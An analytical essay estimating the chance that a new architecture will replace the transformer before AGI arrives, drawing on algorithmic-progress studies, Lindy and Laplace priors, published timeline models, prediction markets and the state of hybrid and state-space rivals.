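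In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 103 transformers and 127 other language models. They credited the transformer with a sevenfold gain, about 20 per cent of all algorithmic progress over nine years, or nearly two years' worth. They calculated the share on a logarithmic scale because successive gains multiply. Five sevenfold gains multiply to a gain of about 17,000-fold, close to their total of 20,000-fold.

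Gundlach and colleagues attribute a much larger share of the gain to the transformer. They extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute typical of notable models in 2023, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The move to the transformer contributed 352-fold, or 72 per cent on the same logarithmic scale. Chinchilla scaling, a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data, contributed 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6-fold. The estimates differ mainly because Gundlach and colleagues let the transformer's advantage grow with compute. Ho and colleagues had warned that their figure could be too low if the transformer made it easier to use more compute.

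The yearly rate of progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design. The algorithms seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but they show only a constant twofold advantage when measured against ordinary transformers. A forecaster who applies the growth rate measured against LSTMs to a scaling law fitted to transformers therefore counts the transformers' steeper slope twice.

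Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer and the choice of good settings for it, have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. With algorithmic progress of 1.3 times a year instead of 3, effective compute would grow 4.9 times a year, and meeting the hypothetical 100,000-fold requirement would take 7.3 years instead of five. This forecast is too pessimistic because it leaves out gains from better data, longer context windows, hardware-specific optimisation and new kinds of training, which Byrnes counts separately.

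Byrnes's example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He guesses that this 600-fold saving could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from better data, but says he is no expert on training language models.

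Others give data an even larger role. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued from experience that forecasters should treat data as a separate factor. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data at small scale by comparing model recipes and text collections from 2019 with those of 2025. Taken at face value, their result means that most of the progress in pretraining came from better data, though they call that reading naive.

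The 72 per cent figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude, and because researchers have spent far more effort tuning transformers than tuning LSTMs at scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in each direction, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together still accounted for most of the gain. But growing returns to scale cannot explain everything. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that improvement more easily.

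These findings conflict with the view of Genewein and colleagues that efficiency has come mostly from many small changes. If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, one change of design produced much of what looks like a smooth trend. Another decade of threefold gains might then require a steady supply of better data or another change of design. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that past rates of progress are a weaker guide to the future if larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile. More compute could then speed up discovery as well as increase the value of old discoveries.

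### Predicting that a discovery will come, but not what it is

Forecasters can't fill this gap by describing the next design. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no scientific method can predict the future growth of knowledge. For a single invention, predicting the idea in detail requires already having it. Suppose someone in 2010 had predicted the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017, in enough detail to explain how attention works and how to train the network. That person would already have invented it.

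Less detailed predictions escape the argument. Byrnes can predict an AI that learns by the same principles as the cortex because he leaves the algorithm blank. A forecaster can also leave everything blank except the rate, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. If a new design has a probability p of appearing in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one within t years is

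1 − (1 − p)^t.

With an invented p of 5 per cent, that gives 23 per cent over five years and 40 per cent over ten.

Language modelling has had only one clear change of design since 2012, so a forecaster has far less data than an insurer with records of thousands of fires. Base rates from other technologies and Lindy estimates, which assume that something will last about as long again as it already has, can supply a rough value for p. But the forecaster would also need to know how much a typical new design changes, and one example cannot establish that.

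Even a good estimate of how often new designs appear might have little visible effect on a published forecast. If the chance of a new design is 5 per cent a year, 77 per cent of simulated five-year periods contain none, so the median date hardly moves. The effect would appear mostly in the earliest dates, so readers who look only at the median will miss it.

### What current timeline models do with a change of design

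The best-known early model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*. It estimated the compute needed to train a system comparable to the human brain, converted expected algorithmic progress into extra compute, and reached a median date of about 2050. The compute threshold does not come from any particular AI architecture, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the model assumes brain-equivalent compute would produce AGI. Developers would also need an algorithm that can use that compute.

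Tom Davidson's *Full Takeoff Model* and Epoch AI's *GATE* keep the brain-based threshold and add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both use an equation from growth economics to convert research effort into software efficiency, then multiply that efficiency by training compute. This calculation doesn't treat a new architecture separately and can only include it in the steady flow of improvements.

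The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, bases its threshold on the performance of present systems. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group's 2025 forecasting model extrapolated a trend in the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete.

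*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, adds company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simplified version of the uplift forecast, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. So (uplift − 1) has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. All three inputs describe transformer-based systems and the companies that sell them.

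In the 2025 post, Kokotajlo asks whether the model should give new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope, but the model's three stages include no such event. He thinks data efficiency and continual learning may be real limits of the present paradigm. But he finds it plausible that much larger versions of present systems could automate nearly all AI research without overcoming those limits, and he expects paradigm shifts soon afterwards. On that view, the present design determines when AI research accelerates, and a new design may still appear before AGI.

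The forecasters adjust the model's output for errors they have not identified, mostly towards later dates. In the 2026 update, Brendan Halstead lowers the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent, and Eli Lifland also moves his dates later. Later dates are a reasonable allowance for unknown obstacles, but an unforeseen design that needed less compute would bring the date forward. In 2025 Kokotajlo widened his range in both directions, which suits this uncertainty better.

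Such models already contain errors as large as many of the effects worked out above. The 2025 revision moved the group's median for full coding automation back by three to five years, mostly because of changes to the model itself, while a hundredfold gain in efficiency would move a date by two years. Changes within the present paradigm can also alter the trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which are still transformers. The 2026 update acknowledges that a single figure for training compute is becoming an unreliable guide to capability.

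### Three groups of forecasters

Expert surveys and prediction markets do not specify an AI design, so a participant can allow for an unknown one without saying so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, groups forecasters by how they think AI progresses.

Scaling maximalists expect present architectures, given more compute and AI help with research, to reach AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. They think better algorithms help but are incidental compared with growth in compute. RAND's main example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

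The paradigm shift advocates accept deep learning as a foundation but think that AGI needs more than scale. They include Yann LeCun and, at the sceptical end, Gary Marcus. Those who expect targeted innovations to be enough put AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and those who expect a more radical break put it in the 2050s or later. The group therefore includes people who expect only what Genewein and colleagues would call an evolution.

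The economic skeptics may accept an early date for the technology, but they expect factories, regulation and the slow adjustment of organisations to delay its economic effects until the 2040s or later.

RAND calls these groups ideal types, and some people combine them. The first two differ over whether AGI needs a new design, which is a separate question from whether one will appear before AGI. A forecaster could believe that transformers would reach AGI by 2035 and still expect a better design in 2031. The second group's dates are later because it expects to wait for discoveries, but a discovery could come early.

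## How likely a new design is before AGI

Forecasts of AGI rarely include a yearly chance that someone will find a new design. One way to estimate that chance uses only the age of the present design. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, did this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a reply to people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He argued that even if AGI does need one, there is a one in four chance that it will arrive within three to five years.

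### The Lindy estimate

If something has lasted T years, the Lindy estimate of the chance that it ends within the next t years is

P = t / (T + t).

If something has lasted T years, the chance that it will end within another t years is t/(T + t). This chance is one half when t equals T and one quarter when t equals T/3. The transformer dates from 2017, so in 2026 T is 9, and the chance of another change that large reaches 25 per cent in three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so for a change as large as that one, T is 16 and the chance reaches 25 per cent in a little over five years. The distribution also has a long tail, and the chance of another transformer-sized change does not reach 90 per cent for 81 years.

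The formula follows if lifetimes obey a power law, as *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) assumes. The chance of surviving to a given age is then inversely proportional to that age raised to some power c, and a design that has already lasted T years has a 1 − (T/(T + t))^c chance of ending within t more years. Alexander's figures correspond to c = 1, for which "as long again" is the median remaining life. If "as long again" means the average remaining life, c must be 2. The time within which the transformer has a 25 per cent chance of being replaced then falls to about 1.4 years, and the chance of a change within ten years rises from 53 to 78 per cent. AI has had too few dominant designs for anyone to measure c.

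The estimate doesn't require the transformer to become harder to replace as it ages. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the pattern also appears when the yearly risk is constant but unknown. Suppose that replacement comes at a constant rate r, and that a forecaster begins by treating every possible rate as equally plausible. After T years without a replacement, high rates have become less believable. Averaging over the rates that remain, the chance of surviving t more years is

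∫₀^∞ T e^(−rT) e^(−rt) dr = T / (T + t),

which is the Lindy formula again. On this reading, the estimate describes a forecaster's ignorance of the rate, and any real knowledge of the rate should replace it. Ord also notes that experiments have confirmed the effect for some categories of things and not for others.

### A race between two dates

If AGI arrives in t years, the chance that a change as large as the transformer comes first is t/(9 + t), and the chance for a change as large as deep learning is t/(16 + t). The last column of the table averages the results for three values of t, weighting four years at 25 per cent, ten at 50 per cent and twenty at 25 per cent.

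| Size of the change | AGI in 4 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 20 years | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the transformer (T = 9) | 31% | 53% | 69% | 51% |
| As large as deep learning (T = 16) | 20% | 38% | 56% | 38% |

Published AGI forecasts give similarly varied answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in early 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, was about 2033. With AGI seven years away, the chance that a transformer-sized change comes first is 44 per cent. A 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, which raises the chance to 70 per cent. The two groups may agree on how often researchers find new designs and still differ widely on whether one will arrive before AGI.

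If AGI in the weaker sense has already arrived, the chance of a new design appearing first is zero. Giving that case a 20 per cent weight lowers the average probability of a transformer-sized change before AGI from 51 to 41 per cent.

### When one date depends on the other

The table treats the two dates as independent, which they probably aren't. If AGI needs a new design, AGI can't come first. The chance that the design precedes it is then 100 per cent for any value of T, provided that AGI arrives at all. Let q be the probability that the present design cannot reach AGI, however far developers extend it. The overall chance of a transformer-sized change before AGI becomes

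q + (1 − q) × 51%,

or 63 per cent if q is 25 per cent, and 76 per cent if q is 50 per cent.

A different error appears if the new design would itself bring AGI. Suppose that transformers alone would reach AGI in ten years, and that any new design would reach it two years after its discovery. AGI could then arrive in year four only if someone found the new design in year two. The new design would therefore be certain to have come first, but the table gives a 31 per cent chance for AGI in four years. The calculation works better if t is the time the present design would take to reach AGI if nothing replaced it. Here t is ten, which gives a 53 per cent chance that the new design comes first. Most published forecasts do not separate the two routes, so their dates are not quite the right values for t.

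Faster research could also bring both AGI and a new design sooner. If AGI arrived in four years because AI had made all research two and a half times as fast, those years would include as much searching for designs as ten ordinary years, and 53 per cent would again be a better estimate of the chance of a new design than 31 per cent.

Another of Alexander's arguments implies a lower figure. He thinks new paradigms have been useful mainly when scaling up the old one no longer improved results. He expects companies to risk little on alternatives while language models keep improving. If progress stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying the proposals they already have until one works. If he is right, a new design will hardly ever appear before AGI unless the transformer stalls, so the overall chance would be close to q and the 51 per cent would drop out of the calculation.

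The transformer's history doesn't fit this account well. In late 2016, Google launched a translation system built on LSTMs that was much better than the previous one. Google researchers published the transformer the following June. They wanted a network that trained faster, and LSTMs were still improving. Companies now have far more invested in a single design than Google had then, so Alexander may still be right about their incentives. But a single group could still discover a new design through a cheap experiment, even if the rest of the industry had no reason to look for one.

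### Which past changes count

Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. The last two changed what language models could do but kept the same architecture, so they should not count as new designs. The list leaves out two plausible candidates, the popularisation of backpropagation in 1986 and the LSTM in 1997.

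The estimate depends heavily on which changes are counted and over what period. The yearly chance p is the number of changes divided by the number of years, and the chance of at least one change in ten years is 1 − (1 − p)^10.

| Changes that count | Number and period | Chance of another within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning and the transformer | 2 in the 59 years since 1967 | 29% |
| The same two, with backpropagation and the LSTM | 4 in the 59 years since 1967 | 50% |
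| The transformer only | 1 in the 16 years since 2010 | 48% |
| The transformer, human feedback and chain of thought | 3 in the 16 years since 2010 | 87% |

The estimate in the first row is probably too low, because few people worked on neural networks for much of that period. The estimate in the last row is too high for a paradigm shift, because two of the three changes it counts were evolutions. The middle rows agree with the Lindy estimate, but this is weak support because they are based on mostly the same few events.

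The starting date of the transformer's dominance is also debatable. It began as a translation model, and its advantage at large scale became widely apparent only with GPT-3 in 2020. Counting from 2020 makes T equal to 6. The chance of replacement then reaches 25 per cent after two years, and the ten-year chance rises to 63 per cent. These chances are higher because the Lindy rule assumes that a shorter record of success makes replacement more likely.

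None of these rates separates foreseen designs from unforeseen ones. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014, but it was a surprise in 2017 that a network could drop the recurrence and rely on attention. If half of all future changes came from designs that nobody now proposes, the chance that the next transformer-sized change was both unforeseen and earlier than AGI would be about 26 per cent, half of the 51 per cent chance that such a change comes before AGI. The one-half share is invented, and nobody has tried to measure it with a survey or market.

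### Whether discoveries are getting harder

The Lindy estimate doesn't account for the amount of research. If researchers find the easiest ideas first, the next design should take longer to find than the last one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measured this effect across several industries. It found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, it estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

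Chip density still kept doubling at a fairly steady pace because the industry kept hiring. Alexander argues that scientific fields likewise usually gain researchers quickly enough to keep the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any earlier field and that AI will soon contribute to the work. He therefore regards the Lindy figures as an upper bound on the wait.

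At the average rate Bloom and colleagues measured, a field has to increase its research effort by about 5.5 per cent a year, doubling it every 13 years, to keep progressing at the same pace. Research effort in AI has grown much faster than that. But their figures describe steady improvement in areas such as chips and crop yields, and the chance of a rare change of design may respond differently to extra effort. A thousand more people improving reinforcement learning for transformers may add little to the chance of finding a different architecture.

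What researchers choose to work on therefore matters as much as how many of them there are. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. The transformer and most of the other ideas behind today's models date from the first period. If he is right, a rate of new designs based on the past five years would be too low. However, he has a commercial interest in promoting this view because his company depends on it being right.

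### A less generous prior

Davidson (2021) examined nearly the same rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, five years before Alexander's essay, and rejected it. His subject was AGI itself, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not yet arrived, and he asked what that person should believe about when AGI would arrive. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, this differs from forecasts such as Cotra's, which consider how AI works and what it still needs.

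Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century method for estimating the chance of an event from a record of trials. After N failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of failure on the next trial at (N + 1)/(N + 2). Davidson counted 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, so the chance of another failure in 2021 was 65/66. Multiplying the yearly chances up to 2036 gives about an 80 per cent chance of continued failure, and so about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by that year. The rule puts the chance of success within the next m years at m/(N + 1 + m), which is almost identical to the Lindy formula.

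Davidson objected mainly to the starting point of Laplace's rule, which gives a 50 per cent chance of success before any trial has taken place. By this rule, an observer in 1956 should have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year. Davidson preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on how often other ambitious technologies have succeeded. His central value of 1 in 300 gives a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Measuring effort in researcher-years raises this to 8 per cent, and measuring it in the compute used for the largest systems raises it to 15 per cent. After combining several versions, he settled on about 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

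Davidson deliberately left all evidence about how close AI had come to AGI out of his 8 per cent figure. He presented it as a prior to be updated on such evidence, and AI's achievements since 2021 provide a great deal of it. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that a new design has plenty of time to appear before AGI. Davidson's objection to Laplace's rule is more useful here than his number, because it also applies to Alexander's estimate, which implies that in 2018, when the transformer was a year old, an equally large advance had an even chance of appearing within twelve months.

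The same correction works for designs. If the chance in the first year is 1/X, and n years have passed without success, Davidson's preferred form of the rule makes the chance of success within m more years

m / (X + n + m − 1).

X is roughly the number of years within which an observer at the start would have expected a 50% chance of success. The table applies the formula to a transformer-sized change, with n = 9 and the same weights for the date of AGI as before. The values of X are illustrative.

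| Chance in the first year | AGI in 4 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 20 years | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 29% | 50% | 67% | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 36% | 53% | 36% |
| 1 in 20 | 13% | 26% | 42% | 27% |

The two lower rows are easier to defend than the first, because seven years separated deep learning from the transformer and the earlier gaps were longer. But the growth of research makes a new design more likely. If researchers run twice as many trials in the next ten years as in an ordinary decade, the ten-year figures in the lower rows rise to 53 and 42 per cent. A range of about 25 to 55 per cent therefore seems reasonable for a change as large as the transformer before AGI, assuming transformers could reach AGI without one, and the chance that they couldn't would raise that range.

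### How forecasters have erred

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, is a well-known example of an expert who underestimated a discovery. In a speech in September 1933, he called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, though he did not know which element would sustain one. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the fission of uranium in 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942.

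Rutherford knew as much as anyone about the nucleus, so his mistake shows that expert dismissal can't rule out a discovery within a decade. It doesn't show how often such dismissals are wrong, because people remember this one for the discovery that followed and forget the many that were correct.

AI researchers have more often erred in the other direction. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon was extrapolating from programs that manipulated symbols according to rules, which had made quick progress on logic and puzzles. That approach stalled, and neural networks overtook it before anyone reached AGI. So a change of design has already upset one confident forecast based on the methods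 of the day. Neural networks were not unforeseen, however, because Frank Rosenblatt had built one in the 1950s.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a more general pattern in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when people made it, and experts' predictions were much like non-experts'. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cautions that the dataset is small. The 2023 survey fits the pattern, with a median 24 years ahead, but the Metaculus forecast does not. Its median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so either the 2020 forecast was far too late or the 2026 one is too early.

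Predictions about the transformer's replacement are rarer. Aidan Gomez, who co-invented the transformer and now heads the AI company Cohere, described one in an April 2025 podcast interview (Unsupervised Learning, *Ep 62*). According to TubeGraph's summary, he said that in 2018 he would have put the chance of still using transformers seven years later at "pretty close to zero". He had expected state-space models to take over. Instead, developers found that they could build the useful parts of those models into transformers.

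The Lindy rule would also have done badly in 2018, though less badly than Gomez. With T equal to 1, it gives the transformer a one-in-eight chance of lasting seven more years. Gomez's mistake is a warning to people who know a rival design well and can see its advantages, because the incumbent can adopt them. Gomez still hopes for new architectures within five to ten years. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also bet that someone will find an architecture as superior to the transformer as the transformer was to the LSTM. The quoted remark includes no date, so it can't settle whether that architecture will come before AGI.

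### What experts say now

Experts still disagree about whether scaling is enough, as Fortune (2026) reported from the January 2026 World Economic Forum in Davos. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do research at the level of Nobel laureates in many fields within two years. The heads of AI companies have a commercial interest in such predictions, and several prominent advocates of a different approach run companies or laboratories building alternatives.

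The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field together with a survey of 475 people (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. More than 60 per cent expected a human-level system to include a large share of symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and concepts.

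The 76 per cent figure is a share of respondents, so it would be a mistake to use it as the value of q. A researcher who answers "unlikely" may still put the chance at 30 per cent. The question also concerned scaling alone. Someone could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect continual learning or better memory to complete the present design, as Genewein and colleagues do. Even the symbolic share might come from ordinary programs that a transformer calls as tools. The survey also predates the reasoning models of the past year and a half, whose results in unfamiliar environments are directly relevant to the question.

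Older surveys add little because their questions were mainly about when human-level AI would come, and the answers can't be separated into those that assumed a new design and those that didn't. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a series of these surveys going back to a 1973 report by Donald Michie. Most covered small or specialised groups, such as 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI.

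### The wager on transformers

AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a "transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will, and Rush bet against it. Frankle is very likely to win, because transformers still lead and a rival has less than four weeks to take over most of the benchmarks.

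Forecasters have followed the question for more than two years. Two Metaculus users, will_aldred and elifland, wrote a version for the site, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). On Manifold, people trade play money on the outcome in the market *Is attention all you need?* The table compares the forecasts from both sites with a Lindy estimate that starts from the transformer's publication in June 2017.

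| Date | Lindy estimate that transformers still lead | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 77% | 72% (Metaculus, 13 forecasters) |
| February 2025 | 80% | 90% (Metaculus, 16 forecasters) |
| November 2025 | 88% | 98% (Metaculus, 19 forecasters) |
| April 2026 | 92% | 64% (Manifold) |

Metaculus forecasters began close to the Lindy estimate but came to think replacement much less likely. In November 2025 the formula still gave a 12 per cent chance of replacement within fourteen months, while the forecasters gave 2 per cent. They could see that no rival was close, and a new design normally needs time to develop before it leads the benchmarks. Over a year or so, that kind of knowledge is better than a rule based only on age, but it helps much less over ten years because the eventual replacement may not exist yet.

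The lower price on Manifold is harder to explain. Some traders may have worried about how the bet would treat borderline cases. One reported that Rush accepts a mixture of experts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. Another asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combine attention with state-space layers. A third sold a position against transformers after concluding that researchers would mostly stop searching for architectures and work on reinforcement learning. The market is also small, and traders who think the price is wrong can win only play money by correcting it.

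A win for Frankle will be weak evidence about AGI, because the bet is about which family of models leads at one moment, on language tasks that favour a text predictor. A design that learned continually from its own actions could exist in a laboratory by then and still do worse on every one of those tasks.

Another market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer?*, is more directly about what precedes AGI. It stood at 44 per cent in late February 2026, down from 51 per cent about three weeks earlier. The market pays out only if someone builds AGI before 2049, so the price is a forecast that assumes AGI arrives by then. Traders therefore thought it slightly more likely than not that the first AGI would use a different architecture.

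That price is only an indirect estimate of the chance of an unforeseen design. Under the market's rules, a model counts as a transformer if attention layers, including linear attention and other direct variants, do most of the mixing between tokens. Many researchers regard Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in *Olmo Hybrid*, as a form of linear attention, so even a model with few ordinary attention layers might qualify. LeCun's JEPA could count for either side, because it is a training method and can run on a transformer. A better design could also appear in 2030, but a much larger transformer could still reach AGI first. The market would then resolve in the transformer's favour even though a new design had appeared before AGI.

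A fall of seven points in three weeks, with no obvious cause, also suggests that a few traders can move the price. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that markets work poorly on distant questions, because participants must tie up their stakes for years. A separate Manifold market, *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, put transformer-like architectures at 63 per cent, but it has hardly been traded and its creator alone will judge the result. The price on the first AGI is best read as a sign that people who follow the field closely do not take it for granted that the transformer will last until AGI.

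## What keeps the transformer in place, and how its rivals are doing

The transformer has outlasted several predictions of its replacement, including one by a co-inventor. It has lasted partly because it keeps improving and partly because companies have spent so much on the current way of building AI that a rival must be far better to justify switching. Shah and colleagues include both reasons in the six claims they use to defend DeepMind's planning assumption. Three of the claims answer the objection that progress will stall, and the rest address the possibility that a new paradigm will take over.

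### Whether the present design is still improving

Shah and colleagues argue against a stall in AI progress. They claim that growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven this progress, can plausibly continue at about its past rate until 2030, and will go on making AI more capable. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, whereas mobile phone use, at its fastest, only doubled each year. For the years to 2030, they rely on a study by Epoch AI, which looked for limits in electricity, chips, training data and the minimum time that each training step takes. The study found that by then developers could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

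The claim that more inputs will keep producing better AI rests mostly on the past record, but newer results support it. In late 2026 the present way of building AI is improving at least as fast as before. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the 169 of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only in September. At the usual rate, a five-point gain would take more than four months. The following week Epoch AI placed OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2, so more than one company has made the gain.

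Gains from scaling up pretraining did slow down. According to Dubach, OpenAI spent at least $500 million on each major training run of a model called Orion, which reached GPT-4's level after a fifth of its training and gained little from the rest. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 and kept the name GPT-5 for a later model. A rival architecture has its best chance when the transformer stops improving, but developers then found further gains in reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, without needing a new architecture.

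The index doesn't show whether the current design can reach AGI. Most benchmarks test what a model can do within one session, so scores could keep rising even if no model ever retained what it learned from experience. The scores also can't show how much of the progress is due to the transformer, because the leading companies keep the details of their architectures secret.

### Why companies keep to one design

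Shah and colleagues cite the present paradigm's head start in money and skills as a reason to doubt that a new one will take over. The cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024, and Nvidia, the largest supplier of the chips, grew about thirtyfold in five years. Companies plan these investments far ahead and fit them to present methods, so a new paradigm couldn't use them as efficiently. Universities and companies have also taught these methods to a large workforce. Coursera, an online course provider, had 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses in 2023. People with this training are best placed to improve the methods they already know, which extends the lead.

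The transformer's head start protects it less against rivals that can reuse what the industry has built. Samuel Albanie, one of the DeepMind co-authors, confirmed to Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that the planning assumption allows for a successor to the transformer. The assumption excludes uploaded brains, which could use little of what the industry has built. A new neural network that learned by gradient descent on Nvidia chips could use most of it, including the skills of many people who now work on transformers. The head start therefore gives strong protection to the paradigm in DeepMind's broad sense, but weaker protection to the transformer.

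Shah and colleagues expect companies to invest little in alternatives as long as the current paradigm keeps producing progress. Unproven ideas are riskier and take longer to pay off, and a successful one could make a company's existing equipment worthless. A good idea can also look bad until someone tests it at great expense. For example, transformers overtook convolutional networks, the older standard for images, only when researchers trained them on far more than the million or so pictures in ImageNet. A company that compared the two on ImageNet alone would have kept the convolutional network.

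They also acknowledge a counterargument, that a design which achieves the same result for less would become more valuable if frontier training keeps getting more expensive. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $8 billion in five years. A design that halved the cost would save $50 million now and about $4 billion then. Shah and colleagues still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment. Rising costs also make failed runs more expensive, so they mainly favour designs that a company can test cheaply and adopt a piece at a time.

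Existing chips work best with designs that can process a whole text in parallel, and Dubach says this is why the transformer won. He argues that a successor with twice the benchmark performance would still lose if it ran three times worse in everyday use.

Poor software can delay a switch from the transformer, even to a design that suits the chips. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, by a member of the team behind that model, reports that the hybrid matched its transformer twin with about half the training data but then needed more compute for reinforcement learning. The hybrid uses less memory on long texts, which should have reduced the compute needed. But the free software for running such models had poorly developed code for the new layers, and the team had to switch off two speed-ups to keep the calculations accurate. The team's fine-tuning recipe, developed on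 transformers, also gave mixed results, with better scores on knowledge and worse ones on long reasoning. In March 2026 the author thought that fixing the software would take another three to six months.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander draws the opposite lesson from the industry's investments. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large data centres now exist. If someone invents a new design in 2030, he argues, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train models the size of a human brain. This is compatible with much of DeepMind's argument, because today's data centres discourage research on designs that can't use them but would speed up work on any design that can. Most proposed neural networks would benefit, since they consist largely of the matrix multiplications that graphics chips do well.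 Spiking networks mostly would not, because they need special chips to run efficiently.

The last of the six claims is that no mature alternative shows nearly as much promise or progress. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no near-competitive alternative, even at an early stage. They conceded that this is not decisive, because science has gone through many paradigm shifts and nobody can know everything AI developers are working on.

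### State-space and hybrid models

The most successful rivals have become parts of transformers. State-space models and other modern recurrent networks keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, whereas an attention layer stores an entry for each one. Merrill and colleagues calculated how much memory a single layer needs at the dimensions of their 7-billion-weight models.

| Type of layer | What it can draw on | Memory per layer |
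|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Every token in a text of about 32,000 | 512 megabytes |
| Attention with shared entries | Every token in a text of about 32,000 | 128 megabytes |
| Attention with shared entries and a sliding window | The latest 4,096 tokens | 16 megabytes |
| Gated DeltaNet | A summary of the whole text | About 1 megabyte |

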